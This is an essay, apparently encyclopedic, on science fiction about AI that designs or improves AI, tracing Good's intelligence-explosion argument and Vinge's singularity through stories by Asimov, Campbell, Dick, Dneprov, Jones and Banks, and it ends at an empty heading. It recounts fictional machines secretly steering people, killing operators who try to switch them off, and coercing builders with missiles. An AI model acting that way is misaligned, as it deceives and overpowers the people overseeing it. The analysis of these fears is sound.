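# Science fiction about AI that writes and improves AI, and the safety fears it expresses

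## What these stories are about and where the idea came from

In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), mathematicians spend several years designing an artificial brain, then use it to design a more complicated one, and so on. Ten such steps produce the Machines, which run the world economy. Susan Calvin, who has worked with robots all her life, says that roboticists no longer understand their own creations.

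Science fiction about AI that writes and improves AI covers any story in which a machine does the job of designing machines, as in Asimov's. The engineering usually takes up a page or two, and the rest of the story deals with the trouble caused by a design no person made. People may be unable to predict what the new machine will do, and may find out too late to stop it. In the three main outcomes writers have imagined, the improved machine stays loyal to people, turns on them, or loses interest in them and goes its own way. In the 2020s, researchers and forecasters have added scenarios, which are stories written as forecasts or warnings about real AI systems, with dates, mechanisms or figures.

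Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system makes a better AI system, which then does the same. The loop can stop at a useful level, as Asimov's does after ten rounds. A runaway loop that takes AI far beyond human intelligence is called an intelligence explosion, a phrase that comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. A superintelligence is a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, though the AI in many stories stays well below that level.

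### Three ways for a machine to improve a machine

A fictional machine may rewrite itself (self-modification), design or program a new machine as its successor, or alter another existing machine, for example by reprogramming a rival or merging with it. Plot summaries often fail to distinguish these cases, though their consequences for people are quite different.

When a machine builds a successor, the two can exist side by side for a while, so the makers can compare them, test the new one while the old one still runs, and decline to switch it on. But the old machine may have something to lose. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, recalled a story in which a machine refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and he answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. Self-improvement would avoid the refusal, but the makers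 could no longer compare old and new, because the earlier version would no longer exist. When a machine alters another machine, a fault or a purpose can also spread into equipment that people have already tested and come to rely on.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected his main machines to design simple robots whose "brains" would stay inside the main machines. He added that if machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit conference and deciding to join into one, which he thought could lead to world government. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) centers on a very similar event, but portrays it as a catastrophe.

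### Good's argument, 1951 to 1965

The fear that machines might overtake people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler wrote about it in the nineteenth century, and Turing gave it a modern form in 1951, in a passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). Turing warned that a machine might think more intelligently than people do, and that even if people kept it subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, they should as a species "feel greatly humbled". His off switch is the simplest example of a restriction, which here means any law, built-in limit, isolation or switch intended to stop a machine from improving itself or others. However, the machine in Turing's warning does not improve itself or design other machines.

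Good supplied the loop, in four short texts spread over fourteen years. Put together, they run as follows.

1. Programming marks the threshold. Good (1951), in a book review for *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, suggested that a machine would probably pass from being a man's intellectual inferior to being his superior if it "could do its own programming". He made the remark in passing, and conceded that such speculation would not have suited the matter-of-fact book under review.
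2. A good enough machine can design a better one. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the printed version of a lecture at IBM, put the cost of the first such machine at perhaps $100 million.
3. At that point an "explosion" occurs. Machines take over all the problems of science and technology, and people no longer need to work.
4. The first designer needs an education. In 1962 Good proposed to start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, to work up at greater expense to that of a baby, and then, for a little more, to that of the baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it for a larger and far more economical design.
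5. The argument then takes its general form. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow.
6. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

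The fifth step has a gap. Good's definition guarantees a machine that can design better machines than people can, but not one that can design a machine better than itself. Good used the word "unquestionably" in place of an argument for this. He did give a reason to expect the change to come quickly. In 1959 he thought it probable that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was close to some critical size, and that the period between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones would therefore be very short. He did not work out whether successive improvements would keep their pace.

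His dates were wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for the whole development, and in 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not before the end of the century. These errors don't affect the logic of the argument, but they are a reason to treat confident timetables with care, both in fiction and outside it.

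The sixth step matters most for the stories, and Good had approached it differently before. In 1959 he wrote that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings". Researchers now call this alignment, meaning that an AI system pursues what its makers intended. By 1965 Good's condition had become docility and, oddly, people were to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They would have to trust its answer before they could check it, and Asimov had left Susan Calvin in roughly the same position.

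Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world. Good valued the machine at a million Keyneses but cautioned that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

Right after stating the docility condition, Good remarked that it was curious how seldom anyone made "this point" outside science fiction, and that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". "This point" may refer to the intelligence explosion, the condition, or both. He cited B. V. Bowden as evidence of how easily able people missed the explosion. Bowden had told British television viewers in August 1962 that there was no sense in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains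 by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine at all, they could fairly probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

### What Vinge added

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor, he called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". After it, machines smarter than people would make the future unpredictable. By a colleague's account, John von Neumann had already used the word singularity in the 1950s for technological progress in general. Vinge's singularity is broader than Good's intelligence explosion because it could come from superhumanly intelligent computers,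 large networks together with their users, people closely linked to computers, or people whom biologists had improved.

Vinge quoted Good at length but thought Good had not taken the idea far enough. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. If so, people could not count on the machine being docile. The comparison is loose, because rabbits did not design humans, whereas the builders of the first machine have some say in what it is for. Later in the same essay, Vinge acknowledged that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions".

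He also suggested that science fiction writers had perhaps felt the first concrete impact of the singularity. He meant writers of "hard" science fiction, which tries to get its science and technology right, because they work out in specific stories what technology may do. They had once been able to put superhuman minds millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". He had said much the same ten years before in the magazine *Omni*, where he wrote that the singularity "already haunts a number of science-fiction writers". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes that piece in its entry *Singularity*.

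A narrower version of the point is that no writer can create a convincing character smarter than the writer. The 1993 essay is about futures, not characters, but Vinge had run into the narrower problem in his own fiction. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001) he recalls planning a story, as a high school senior in 1962, about the first man with a direct link between mind and computer. His younger sister found it dull apart from the experiment on a chimpanzee. So he wrote about the chimpanzee, sold that story to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, and put off "the important story, the one with a human hero". When he later tried a story about a superintelligent human being, Campbell rejected it with the words "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

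The evidence for this is one novelist's testimony and an editor's letter that supports it, and writers have kept producing such stories. Vinge's essay helps explain how. It separates weak superhumanity, a mind equivalent to a human one that runs much faster, from strong superhumanity, a mind of a different order. He observed that a dog's mind running at very high speed might live through a thousand years without reaching one human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence was based on the weak kind. A novelist can write that kind, because an author can spend a month on a reply that the machine gives in a second. To write about a stronger mind, a novelist can keep the machine offstage and tell the story through the people it has left behind.

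### From metal to training code

As the technology readers knew changed, so did what a fictional machine had to alter to improve itself or another machine. The periods below overlap, and a few well-known works represent each one.

- 1920s and 1930s: bodies and brains. Improvement means manufacture. The Robots of Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) are made of artificial flesh, and once the written formula burns they cannot produce any more of their kind. Metal was the commoner material, as in "The Last Evolution" (1932), in which machines build better machines; its author was the same John W. Campbell who later told Vinge that his story could not be written.
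- 1950s: calculated designs. The designer is now a giant calculator, and what it hands on is a set of results too long for anyone to work through. After "The Evitable Conflict" Asimov stretched the series over cosmic time in "The Last Question" (1956), in which great computers design and build their own successors.
- 1960s to 1980s: programs. A machine can now grow without anyone touching the hardware. The central figure of Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977) is a program that spreads from computer to computer. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984) a special police force watches for AIs that try to make themselves smarter. Good's remark about a machine doing its own programming was by then more than thirty years old.
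- 1990s on: source code, the text that programmers write and computers carry out. Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) opens with a piece of software growing a new mind from a string of instruction codes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, coined the term "seed AI" for a system that can change its own architecture as well as learn. In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) the artificial companions write an upgrade for themselves, and their owners hear about it afterwards.
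- 2020s: trained models that write training code. Engineers do not write a present-day AI model line by line. They write training code, which adjusts a vast set of numbers until the model performs well on its data. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an invented company sets its models to work on the research that produces the next models.

The latest picture is in one respect the closest to Good's own, because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network and expected people to teach it by reward and correction, much as they teach a child. Part of this picture is now real. Anthropic, an American AI company, reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its software as of May 2026, and that human review of this code had become the new bottleneck. A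 model that writes training code changes how its successor is made. Reviewers can read that code, but the successor is a mass of numbers that neither they nor the model can read the way they read a program.

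## Stories in which machines that build better machines stay loyal

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, wrote in a Christchurch newspaper that people were creating their own successors in the machines. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) quotes his forecast that man would probably be "better off in his state of domestication" under the machines than in the wild. He reasoned that the machines would still depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring, so they would probably treat people kindly. But in the same letter Butler also imagined machines that could reproduce on their own, which would not have this reason to be kind.

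Stories in which machines design their own successors can't rely on Butler's reason. The hopeful ones instead assume that people build service into the first machine and that each machine passes it on to the next. In Asimov's *I, Robot*, George Weston expresses the first half of this assumption when he defends his child's robot nursemaid, Robbie, against his wife's suspicions. He tells her that Robbie "just can't help being faithful and loving and kind" because his makers created his whole mind for that purpose. The second half is harder to defend because machines do the designing after the first round, but most of the stories accept it without justification.

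### From F-1 to the golden sphere

Campbell (1932) tests the assumption with a war in *The Last Evolution*. By 2538 machines do all the productive work, and most of the two million people left spend their time on games, athletics and mock battles. A few still do science alongside the machines. The machines reason from facts and always reach a conclusion eventually, while people sometimes reach it first without knowing how. Then the Outsiders arrive from another star. Their green beam burns out nerves and kills all life, including microbes, but doesn't harm machines. The defenders destroy the first hundred ships and learn that almost ten thousand more are a few days away.

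The machines respond by building a better machine, F-1. Nearly all of them work on it together, and they finish it in a day. They feed it everything that every science machine has ever observed, which takes up about a tenth of its memory. F-1 knows all the sciences, while its makers were specialized as chemists, physicists or rulers. It still lacks intuition, so it asks Roal, one of the two greatest human scientists, what he is thinking about. Roal is lying on a couch, wondering why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls all the way into the proton. F-1 slowly follows the thought and works out from it that the Outsiders get their power by annihilating matter. It then builds a machine half Roal's size that can draw on the same power. The effort burns out F-1's generators and destroys a science machine that had floated too close.

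The new machine, F-2, has the power source and an unlimited memory that already holds everything the people and machines around it have done and seen. It first decides against repairing its maker, F-1. It tells the others that F-1's generators could be fixed, but "It is not worth it, my type is better." It then dissolves F-1 in a stream of light, and nobody objects.

F-2 next makes C-R-U-1, a still smaller machine whose job is instead to coordinate and give orders. It directs the machines as they build an automatic factory within hours and send up nearly ten thousand tiny fighting ships, each intelligent and willing to sacrifice itself. The machines lose. F-2 had concluded that no screen could stop the death beam, but the Outsiders have one that does. By the time F-2 works out how to make such a screen, it can shelter only Roal and his colleague Trest, and every other living thing on Earth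 dies.

For the last step, F-2 again takes a hint from Roal, who has speculated that evolution will end in a machine of pure force. F-2 builds a power plant nearly 500 feet high and uses it to make a glowing sphere a foot across, with no metal parts to rust or break. The sphere tells F-2 that things of matter are inefficient, adds "I can exist quite alone", and fires. F-2 has already moved out of the way and destroys the sphere with a beam from the power plant. F-2 then makes a second sphere, this one golden. It remarks that F-2 once came near destroying all things, then doubles in size and flies off to meet the invaders. It turns their flagship inside out and back again without damaging it, and sends the whole fleet home alive.

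Campbell has the invaders, rather than the machines, wipe out humanity. The machines fight for people almost desperately, and F-2 promises the last two humans to carry on in the name of their race. On that reading, Campbell makes the strongest claim possible in a loyalty story, that people can die out even though their machines did nothing wrong. Taylor and Dorin find the story more optimistic than S. Fowler Wright's "Automata" (1929), an earlier magazine story in which the machines take over.

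Several details undercut this picture of loyal machines, though. Campbell puts the human population at close to ten billion in 2100 and two million in 2500, a fall to one person in every five thousand, and he gives no cause. There had been no war, and the Outsiders, who later wipe out the remaining humans, had not yet arrived. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a book chapter on the same period, points to an equally unexplained crash in human births in Čapek's *R.U.R.*

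F-2 serves people faithfully, but it judges F-1 by the rule that the better type replaces the worse, and by that rule people would be replaced too. In the dark shelter, Roal calls man a parasite who lived first on plants and then on what his machines made, and he reasons that nature has now economically removed him. One machine answers that they all fought with all their powers to save mankind. But F-2 ends its record, some 125,000 years later, by agreeing that Roal was right.

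The first sphere is the hardest detail to reconcile with the machines' loyalty. Campbell describes the ordinary machines as built for cooperation and unable to exist independently. The first sphere can exist alone, and it attacks its maker, F-2, within moments, as Butler's reasoning would lead us to fear. F-2 survives because it has a separate power plant at hand that is, for the moment, stronger than the sphere. The golden sphere, F-2's second attempt, is also independent, but it is gentle, and Campbell never explains what F-2 did differently.

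### Machines that govern

Governing a world at peace is a harder test of a machine's loyalty than fighting a war for survival. In such a war everyone agrees on what would help, but in peacetime people disagree about what is good for them, and a machine that serves all of them will sometimes have to act against a few.

Asimov took up this case in "The Evitable Conflict". After ten rounds of design there are four Machines, one for each region of the Earth, and humans can no longer check them. Under their advice war, famine and unemployment have disappeared. The Machines have no police or other means of forcing anyone, and people follow the advice because it works. The Machines' loyalty comes from the First Law of Robotics, which makes robots unable to hurt a person or stand by while a person gets hurt.

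In 2052 small things begin to go wrong. World Steel has overproduced by twenty thousand long tons, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a food plant in China is laying men off. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects the Society for Humanity, an association of powerful men who dislike taking advice from Machines. He thinks its members are ignoring the advice in order to discredit it. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from every responsible post and make all future applicants swear that they do not belong, and he admits that this will take away some basic civil liberties.

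Susan Calvin tells him not to bother. She argues that the Machines know from past data who tends to disobey and by how much, so they adjust their advice until the disobedience itself produces the right result. They also apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, which is a major change to the law. Losing the Machines would hurt humanity's economy more than anything else could, so they protect themselves for people's sake. The errors are their way of removing the Society's members from positions of influence.

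This is a strong case for the hopeful view because people suffer so little. Rama Vrasayana loses his iodine plant and becomes an engineer in the rival one, on lower pay. The canal's chief engineer turns down a lesser post and resigns. Nobody goes to prison or has to swear an oath. Byerley's own remedy would have been much harsher. In an earlier story, Calvin said that a robot in office would be incapable of tyranny, corruption, stupidity or prejudice. The contrast with Byerley's remedy seems to support her, though less strongly if she is also right in thinking that Byerley is a robot.

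The drawback is that the Machines keep their reasons secret. When Byerley's staff asked a Machine about the steel error, it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Calvin takes this to mean that the truth would make people unhappy and hurt their pride. When Byerley objects that mankind has lost its say in its own future, she answers that it never had any, since it was always at the mercy of the climate, war, and economic forces it did not understand. This is the best argument in the story, but it is only half right, because the Machines, unlike a drought, notice the people who are trying to defeat them and arrange for them to lose their jobs. Calvin also concedes that her whole theory is a guess, based on a lifetime's experience with robots.

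In Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), the same trust lasts until the end of the universe. In 2061 a computer called Multivac, which adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do it fast enough, has worked out how to run the Earth on sunlight. Two drunken technicians ask it whether people will ever be able to reverse entropy, the slow running down of everything, and it replies that it does not have enough data. Over the following ages people ask its successors the same question and get the same reply. Humans eventually stop designing the computers. Each Universal AC, as the computer is called by then, spends a million years or more collecting what it needs to build a better successor, which takes on its data and individuality. After the stars have gone out and the last human minds have merged with the final computer, it keeps working on the question because it has answered all the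 others. It finds the answer when nobody is left to tell, and demonstrates it by starting the universe again.

No other machine in these stories stays loyal for so long, and Asimov hints at how the loyalty might last. Each new computer receives the unanswered question along with the data, so it inherits the unfinished job. But this job is unusually easy to pass on, because the question stays the same for trillions of years. The meaning of "look after people" would change whenever people did, and by the end of this story humans no longer have bodies.

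The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks wrote the fullest account of ordinary life under such machines. His Culture series, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), describes a spacefaring civilization of trillions of people with no money and hardly any laws. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and artificial worlds and design new Minds. They keep people healthy for centuries and give them almost any material thing they ask for, and most Minds seem to enjoy human company.

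Banks's Minds are citizens with tempers and opinions, bound by nothing like the First Law, and a few of them wander off on their own. *Look to Windward* (2000) partly explains why the rest stay. An AI built without any of its makers' outlook leaves the material universe almost at once, so the Minds that remain have something of the Culture's own values. On this account, loyalty is more a matter of upbringing than of law. It can survive many rounds of redesign because the designers at each round share the values and want them to continue. The Culture's people therefore depend on the Minds continuing to want this.

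### Idle, dependent or unnecessary

The same writers object that people may not benefit even if the machines stay loyal forever.

Campbell made the case himself in "The Machine" (1935), published under the name Don A. Stuart. The story is set in the early twenty-second century. Since the 1950s, a thinking machine from another planet has supplied everyone on Earth with food, warmth and perfectly safe flying cars. Most people lounge about or play games, but a few hobbyists grow vegetables or build things from old plans. One of them, Tal Mason, has just finished an airplane that the Machine forbids him to fly. Then everything stops, and the Machine announces that it is leaving. It once left its builders on its home planet, who had let it do everything for them, forgotten how to look after themselves and come to worship it. It left so that they would have to learn again, and it now sees the same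 thing happening on Earth.

Accounts differ on what the Machine's makers had told it to do. mporcius (2021), a blogger who read the story in a scan of the original magazine, says it was commanded to improve people's lives. If so, it was strictly following its order when it left, because it had found that its help made lives worse. Taylor and Dorin say it was told to make better versions of itself. That order didn't mention people, so the Machine's care for them and its decision to leave would need some other explanation.

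Unlike Asimov's Machines, which decide that people need them and stay without telling anyone what they are doing, Campbell's Machine decides that people need to live without it, makes a speech and leaves. It accepts that a great many individuals will die for the good of the race, and they do. When the food stops and the nights turn cold, most people become savages and some turn to cannibalism. Mason and a minority who have taught themselves practical skills escape to an abandoned northern city and get its old equipment working.

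The cure lasts only a few generations. Mason's people drift south, where they can pick their food off the trees, and they stop working and begin to worship the lost Machine as "Gaht". In the sequel "The Invaders", set three thousand years after the departure, people are living carefree in a garden world when aliens land and enslave them. In Campbell's own telling, then, ease ruins people whether it comes from a machine or a warm climate, so idleness is a weak argument against machines in particular. mporcius reads the stories as a warning that comfort makes the race degenerate "culturally and genetically", and the aliens reverse the decline by selective breeding. The genetic part is bad biology. Practical skills can vanish in a few generations if nobody teaches them, but inherited ability changes much more slowly.

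The editor Lester del Rey later described "The Machine" as a surprise to its first readers, who he said all wished for a day when machines would make everything easy. That may be true of magazine readers in 1935, but the fear that such ease would weaken people was much older. Taylor and Dorin find it in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where machines make people's powers so equal that the human body might waste away, and in George Eliot's last book (1879).

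The objection that loyal machines make people dependent is more serious than the objection that they make people idle, because it doesn't require a theory about character. People who cannot feed themselves are in danger if the machine breaks down, leaves or is destroyed, and loyalty can only prevent it from leaving. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the machine that keeps everyone alive underground is not hostile, but their world ends when its repair system wears out.

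Asimov's four regional officials disagree about whether people lose their initiative under the Machines. In Shanghai, Ching Hso-lin cheerfully calls his job a sinecure because the Machine does all the work. In Geneva, Madame Szegeczowska compares Europe to Greece under the Roman Empire, which she describes as "a sort of death, but it was restful". Lincoln Ngoma, whose Tropic Region has thinned its jungles and watered its deserts, sees no loss of initiative and calls the Machine a convenience. "We could do without it, if we had to," he tells Byerley. He may be right, and his booming capital is decent evidence that people can stay energetic under a machine's guidance. But if Calvin's theory holds, nobody will ever find out whether people could do without the Machines, because the Machines ease those who try out of their jobs.

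The last charge is that people become unnecessary. The writers usually answer it by giving humans something that machines cannot do, though it tends to be a small thing. In "The Last Evolution" humans have the intuitive leap. Remarks by Roal lead to the machines' two great advances, F-1's new source of power and F-2's sphere of pure force. But Campbell also says that machines always reach the right conclusion eventually, so Roal only saves them time. In "The Evitable Conflict" Hiram Mackenzie, the Northern official, points to the expert buyers who grade cotton by pulling at a tuft of it. The Machine cannot replace them because they cannot explain how they do it. A present-day learning system could learn the skill without an explanation, given enough tufts that the buyers had already graded. In *Consider Phlebas* Banks introduces Fal 'Ngeestra, a young woman who is one of only a handful of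 people, in a population of trillions, whose hunches are as good as a Mind's calculations.

Banks's main answer to the objection that people in the Culture are not needed is that a life can be worth living without being useful to anyone. His characters spend several hundred years climbing mountains, studying, throwing parties and falling in love. He also gives the objection to Horza, the central figure of *Consider Phlebas*, and gives him every chance to prove it. Horza fights for the Culture's enemies because he believes that a people ruled by its machines has reached an evolutionary dead end. He dies without changing anyone's mind, and the Mind he was hunting takes his name in his memory. Readers are left to decide whether this refutes him. Those who think that people need to be needed will still see the Culture's citizens as well-kept pets, however kind the Minds are, because their objection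 is not about how the Minds behave.

Another complaint is that the loyal machines in these stories mostly decide for themselves what loyalty requires. Campbell's Machine leaves without asking anyone, and Asimov's Machines hide that they are steering humanity. In Banks's *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's machines maneuver a bored champion into a tournament that will bring down a cruel empire, and he learns why they sent him only when it is over. Banks does at least let people leave the Culture. When it goes to war in *Consider Phlebas*, the faction that opposes the war breaks away, though it takes some Minds with it.

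## Stories in which machines that build better machines turn on people

Butler thought machines would treat people kindly as long as they needed people to feed and repair them. S. Fowler Wright imagined machines that no longer needed people in "Automata", published in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929. He projected the accelerating pace of invention in his own day into the far future. As *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes the plot, the machines first learn to do without human servicing, then reproduce and design their own offspring, and the human race eventually dies out.

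Wright treats this as the next stage of evolution, so his story has no villain. People lose control once machines can maintain themselves, a change that would have looked like a way to save labor when it came. He doubts that people admiring the machines that made newspapers and needles could have imagined what would follow, any more than "the first ape that drew the sheltering branches together" could have foreseen a cathedral. Only a war that destroyed the world's machinery, and the conditions for making more, could have prevented the takeover.

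The story is not much use as a warning if only such a war can help, and like Good's dates it depends on projecting a trend. It also doesn't explain why machines that no longer need people would get rid of them rather than ignore them. Later writers explained this by war, which Wright had thought of as the cure. In their stories, people build the first machine as a weapon and then let it improve because an enemy might get ahead.

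### Weapons left to improve themselves

In Philip K. Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), the handover to machines takes place during a world war that has lasted six years. The Soviet Union attacked first and came close to winning. Most of North America is in ruins, the governments on the American side have moved to the Moon, and the troops they left behind hide in cellars and sewers. American technicians then develop the claws, metal spheres with spinning blades that track the warmth of living bodies. Automatic factories deep underground behind the Soviet lines make the claws. They attack anyone, so each American soldier wears a wrist tab whose radiation disables any claw that comes near.

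The technicians keep improving the claws, which become able to repair themselves. By now people are afraid to go near the factories and leave them to run alone. The factories start to design new types, and nobody on the American side notices when this begins. Major Hendricks gets a hint of it as he walks to a meeting at the Soviet command post and a kind of robot he has never seen goes past. He reflects that there are more and more unfamiliar types, and concludes that the claws have apparently won the war.

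The Soviet soldiers know better, because the new types look like people. One is a wounded man on a crutch who begs to come into the bunker, and another is a thin little boy called David who carries a teddy bear. Once one gets inside, it lets in the others, and a lead lining protects them against the tabs. When the Soviet command found this out, it sent a runner to ask the Americans for talks. The older claws cut him to pieces outside the American bunker while two soldiers watched and decided that they need not shoot. His note asked for a conference on matters of "grave urgency" but gave no details, so the claws had killed the one man who might have warned the Americans about them.

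Two of the Americans justify the claws in almost the same words: "If we hadn't invented them, they would have." Nobody in the story tests this claim. After nearly a year of fighting the claws, the Soviet side has apparently fielded nothing like them, and its leaders ask to talk as soon as they understand the danger. The argument explains why a losing army would build a weapon that frightens its own soldiers, but not why the army let the factories design the claws. It did so because the claws were working and nobody wanted to stand near them.

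Dick's machines don't need to hate people to kill them. Rudi, one of three survivors Hendricks meets near the Soviet bunker, calls them "machines with a job". The other two, Klaus and Tasso, agree that the claws are only doing what the Americans built them to do. Klaus and Tasso turn out to be claws themselves, which makes their word suspect, but Rudi is human and his account fits everything the machines do. The original order was to find and kill living people, except those wearing tabs. The machines that the factories later designed still follow that order, but without the exception.

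Tasso even praises the little one-seat rocket that Hendricks has shown her, and tells him that the things people, her makers, build are their greatest achievement. She takes off in it for the Moon with the directions he gave her. He then discovers that she is a machine. As several more Tassos close in on him, his last thought is about the bomb she used earlier to destroy the Davids. One of the factories must have designed it to use against the other factories' machines. He feels a little better knowing that the machines have begun an arms race of their own.

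The redesign is the weakest point in the story. Dick never explains how a former atomic missile factory learned that soldiers will open a door for a child with a teddy bear. Designing that disguise takes some understanding of people, and the earlier model, a small sphere with blades, does not seem to have had any to pass on.

In Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island" (1958), no machine designs anything. Dneprov was a physicist at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, according to Larque Press's *International Science Fiction No. 2* (2018). The website Biblioklept reprinted the story's opening in English under the title *Read "Crabs on the Island," sixties Soviet sci-fi by Anatoly Dneprov* (2019). Cookling, a military engineer, lands on a scorched tropical island two miles across with ten crates and an assistant, Bud, who narrates. Seven of the crates hold only lumps of iron, copper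 and zinc, which the two men spend three days spreading around the island. The last holds a metal crab that weighs about ten pounds and runs on sunlight. Cookling says they have come to test Darwin's theory.

In Anatoly Dnieprov's story, a mechanical crab eats metal and builds another crab, and soon there are many. Schlock Value's review *"Crabs Take Over the Island" by Anatoly Dnieprov* (2021) recounts that Cookling plans to drop such crabs in enemy country, where they would cut up the tanks and guns and multiply. When Bud asks what would stop them from crossing back and doing the same to Cookling's own side, Cookling says this can be worked out later.

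When the metal runs out, he starts the part of the experiment he cares about most. Each copy differs slightly from its parent, so he lets the crabs fight over one another's bodies and expects the winners to be better than anything he could design in a laboratory. Whole types appear and die out within days. Small, quick crabs dominate for a while, but they have no batteries, which keeps them light, so they stop moving at sunset and larger crabs take them apart.

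The crabs improve, as Cookling wanted, but at getting metal, because that is all the island rewards. He had assumed that this would also make them better weapons. Dneprov mentions in passing at the start that the engineer has false teeth. Eventually the crabs ignore Bud and hunt Cookling for the metal in his mouth, and one kills him. A schooner picks Bud up, and when the captain asks whether to bring the enormous machine on the beach, Bud says he sees no need. Schlock Value takes this to mean either that the experiment is over or that the crabs will find their own way off the island.

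The timetable is unrealistic, because random changes to a working machine nearly always break it, and real selection would need far more than a few days and a few crates of metal to produce a better crab. But Dneprov's version of the fear assumes very little. His machines have no intelligence, plans or attitude toward people. They only copy themselves imperfectly and compete, and they get better at something that nobody chose. Strictly speaking, this is not recursive self-improvement, since scarcity does the selecting rather than the crabs, but it is just as dangerous for the people on the island.

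The danger in these three stories doesn't depend on machines hating people. In Dick's and Dneprov's, people hand over the design work to machines because they want to beat a rival. An army that is losing has no time to inspect each new type, and an engineer who wants a better weapon than the enemy's can always put off working out how to stop it until it is built, when there may be nobody left to stop it.

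### Computers in charge of the missiles

In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), people give up control before any machine has improved anything. Charles Forbin and his team build Colossus to run the American nuclear arsenal. A computer has no temper and cannot panic, so they expect it to deter an attack more reliably than a president could. To protect it from the enemy, they seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply and defenses, which also prevents them from getting in to switch it off.

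In Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a link to it. The two computers begin with multiplication tables and within hours reach mathematics that is new to the scientists watching. They settle on a language that nobody else can read. Their governments, worried that the computers may be sharing secrets, cut the link. Each computer then launches a missile at the other's country. The leaders restore the link too late to save a Soviet oil complex and the town beside it, and the two computers act as one from then on.

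The merger creates the world government that Good had imagined, and the merged machine then demands a larger successor. It supplies the design and orders people to clear an island for the site, the Isle of Wight in the novel and Crete in the film. Forbin and his colleagues cannot refuse to build it, because the existing machine threatens them with missiles.

People lose control of Colossus on the day the mountain is sealed, because Forbin can no longer turn it off. At that point, Colossus is still exactly the machine he designed. The scientists stop understanding the computers only later, when the machines invent their own language, and by then Forbin can't act on the warning.

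Jones also gives Colossus a better case than most fictional tyrants have. Its builders made it to prevent war, and it has. In the film it promises to tackle famine and disease next, and tells people that freedom is an illusion and that they will lose nothing but their pride. But its builders never specified that people should have a say in how it kept the peace. Colossus has its opponents shot, whereas Asimov's Machines only moved theirs to worse jobs. Someone who expected a nuclear war otherwise might still accept the bargain. The film ends with Forbin refusing it.

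The *Terminator* films start from nearly the same arrangement, but their scripts contain little about self-improvement. In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains the catastrophe in a few sentences. Defense computers that people had connected to everything "got smart", saw all humanity as a threat and decided to exterminate it. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defense on August 4, 1997. Skynet starts to "learn at a geometric rate" and becomes self-aware on August 29. Its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fires on Russia so that the Russian counterattack will kill them.

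Skynet improves the machines it sends out. Reese mentions automated factories and says that an older series of Terminators had rubber skin and was easy to spot, while the new ones pass for human. Dick's claws progress in a similar way, from spheres to robots that look like refugees. Neither film shows Skynet rewriting its own program or designing a better Skynet. Learning at a geometric rate may involve something of the sort, but nobody explains how.

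In *Terminator 2*, engineers at Cyberdyne are developing the processor that will lead to Skynet by copying the damaged chip of a Terminator that Skynet sent back in time. Skynet's design therefore comes from a machine that Skynet itself produced. This loop is more a puzzle about time travel than a form of self-improvement, because no version in it has to be better than the one before.

The line that bears most directly on the fear of successors is in a scene cut from the cinema release of *Terminator 2* and restored in the longer version. The captured Terminator says that Skynet sets its machines' chips to read-only when it sends them out alone, so that they cannot learn. Skynet evidently had the same worry about its creations that its operators had about Skynet, and it took more precautions than they did.

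### Instructions from an archive

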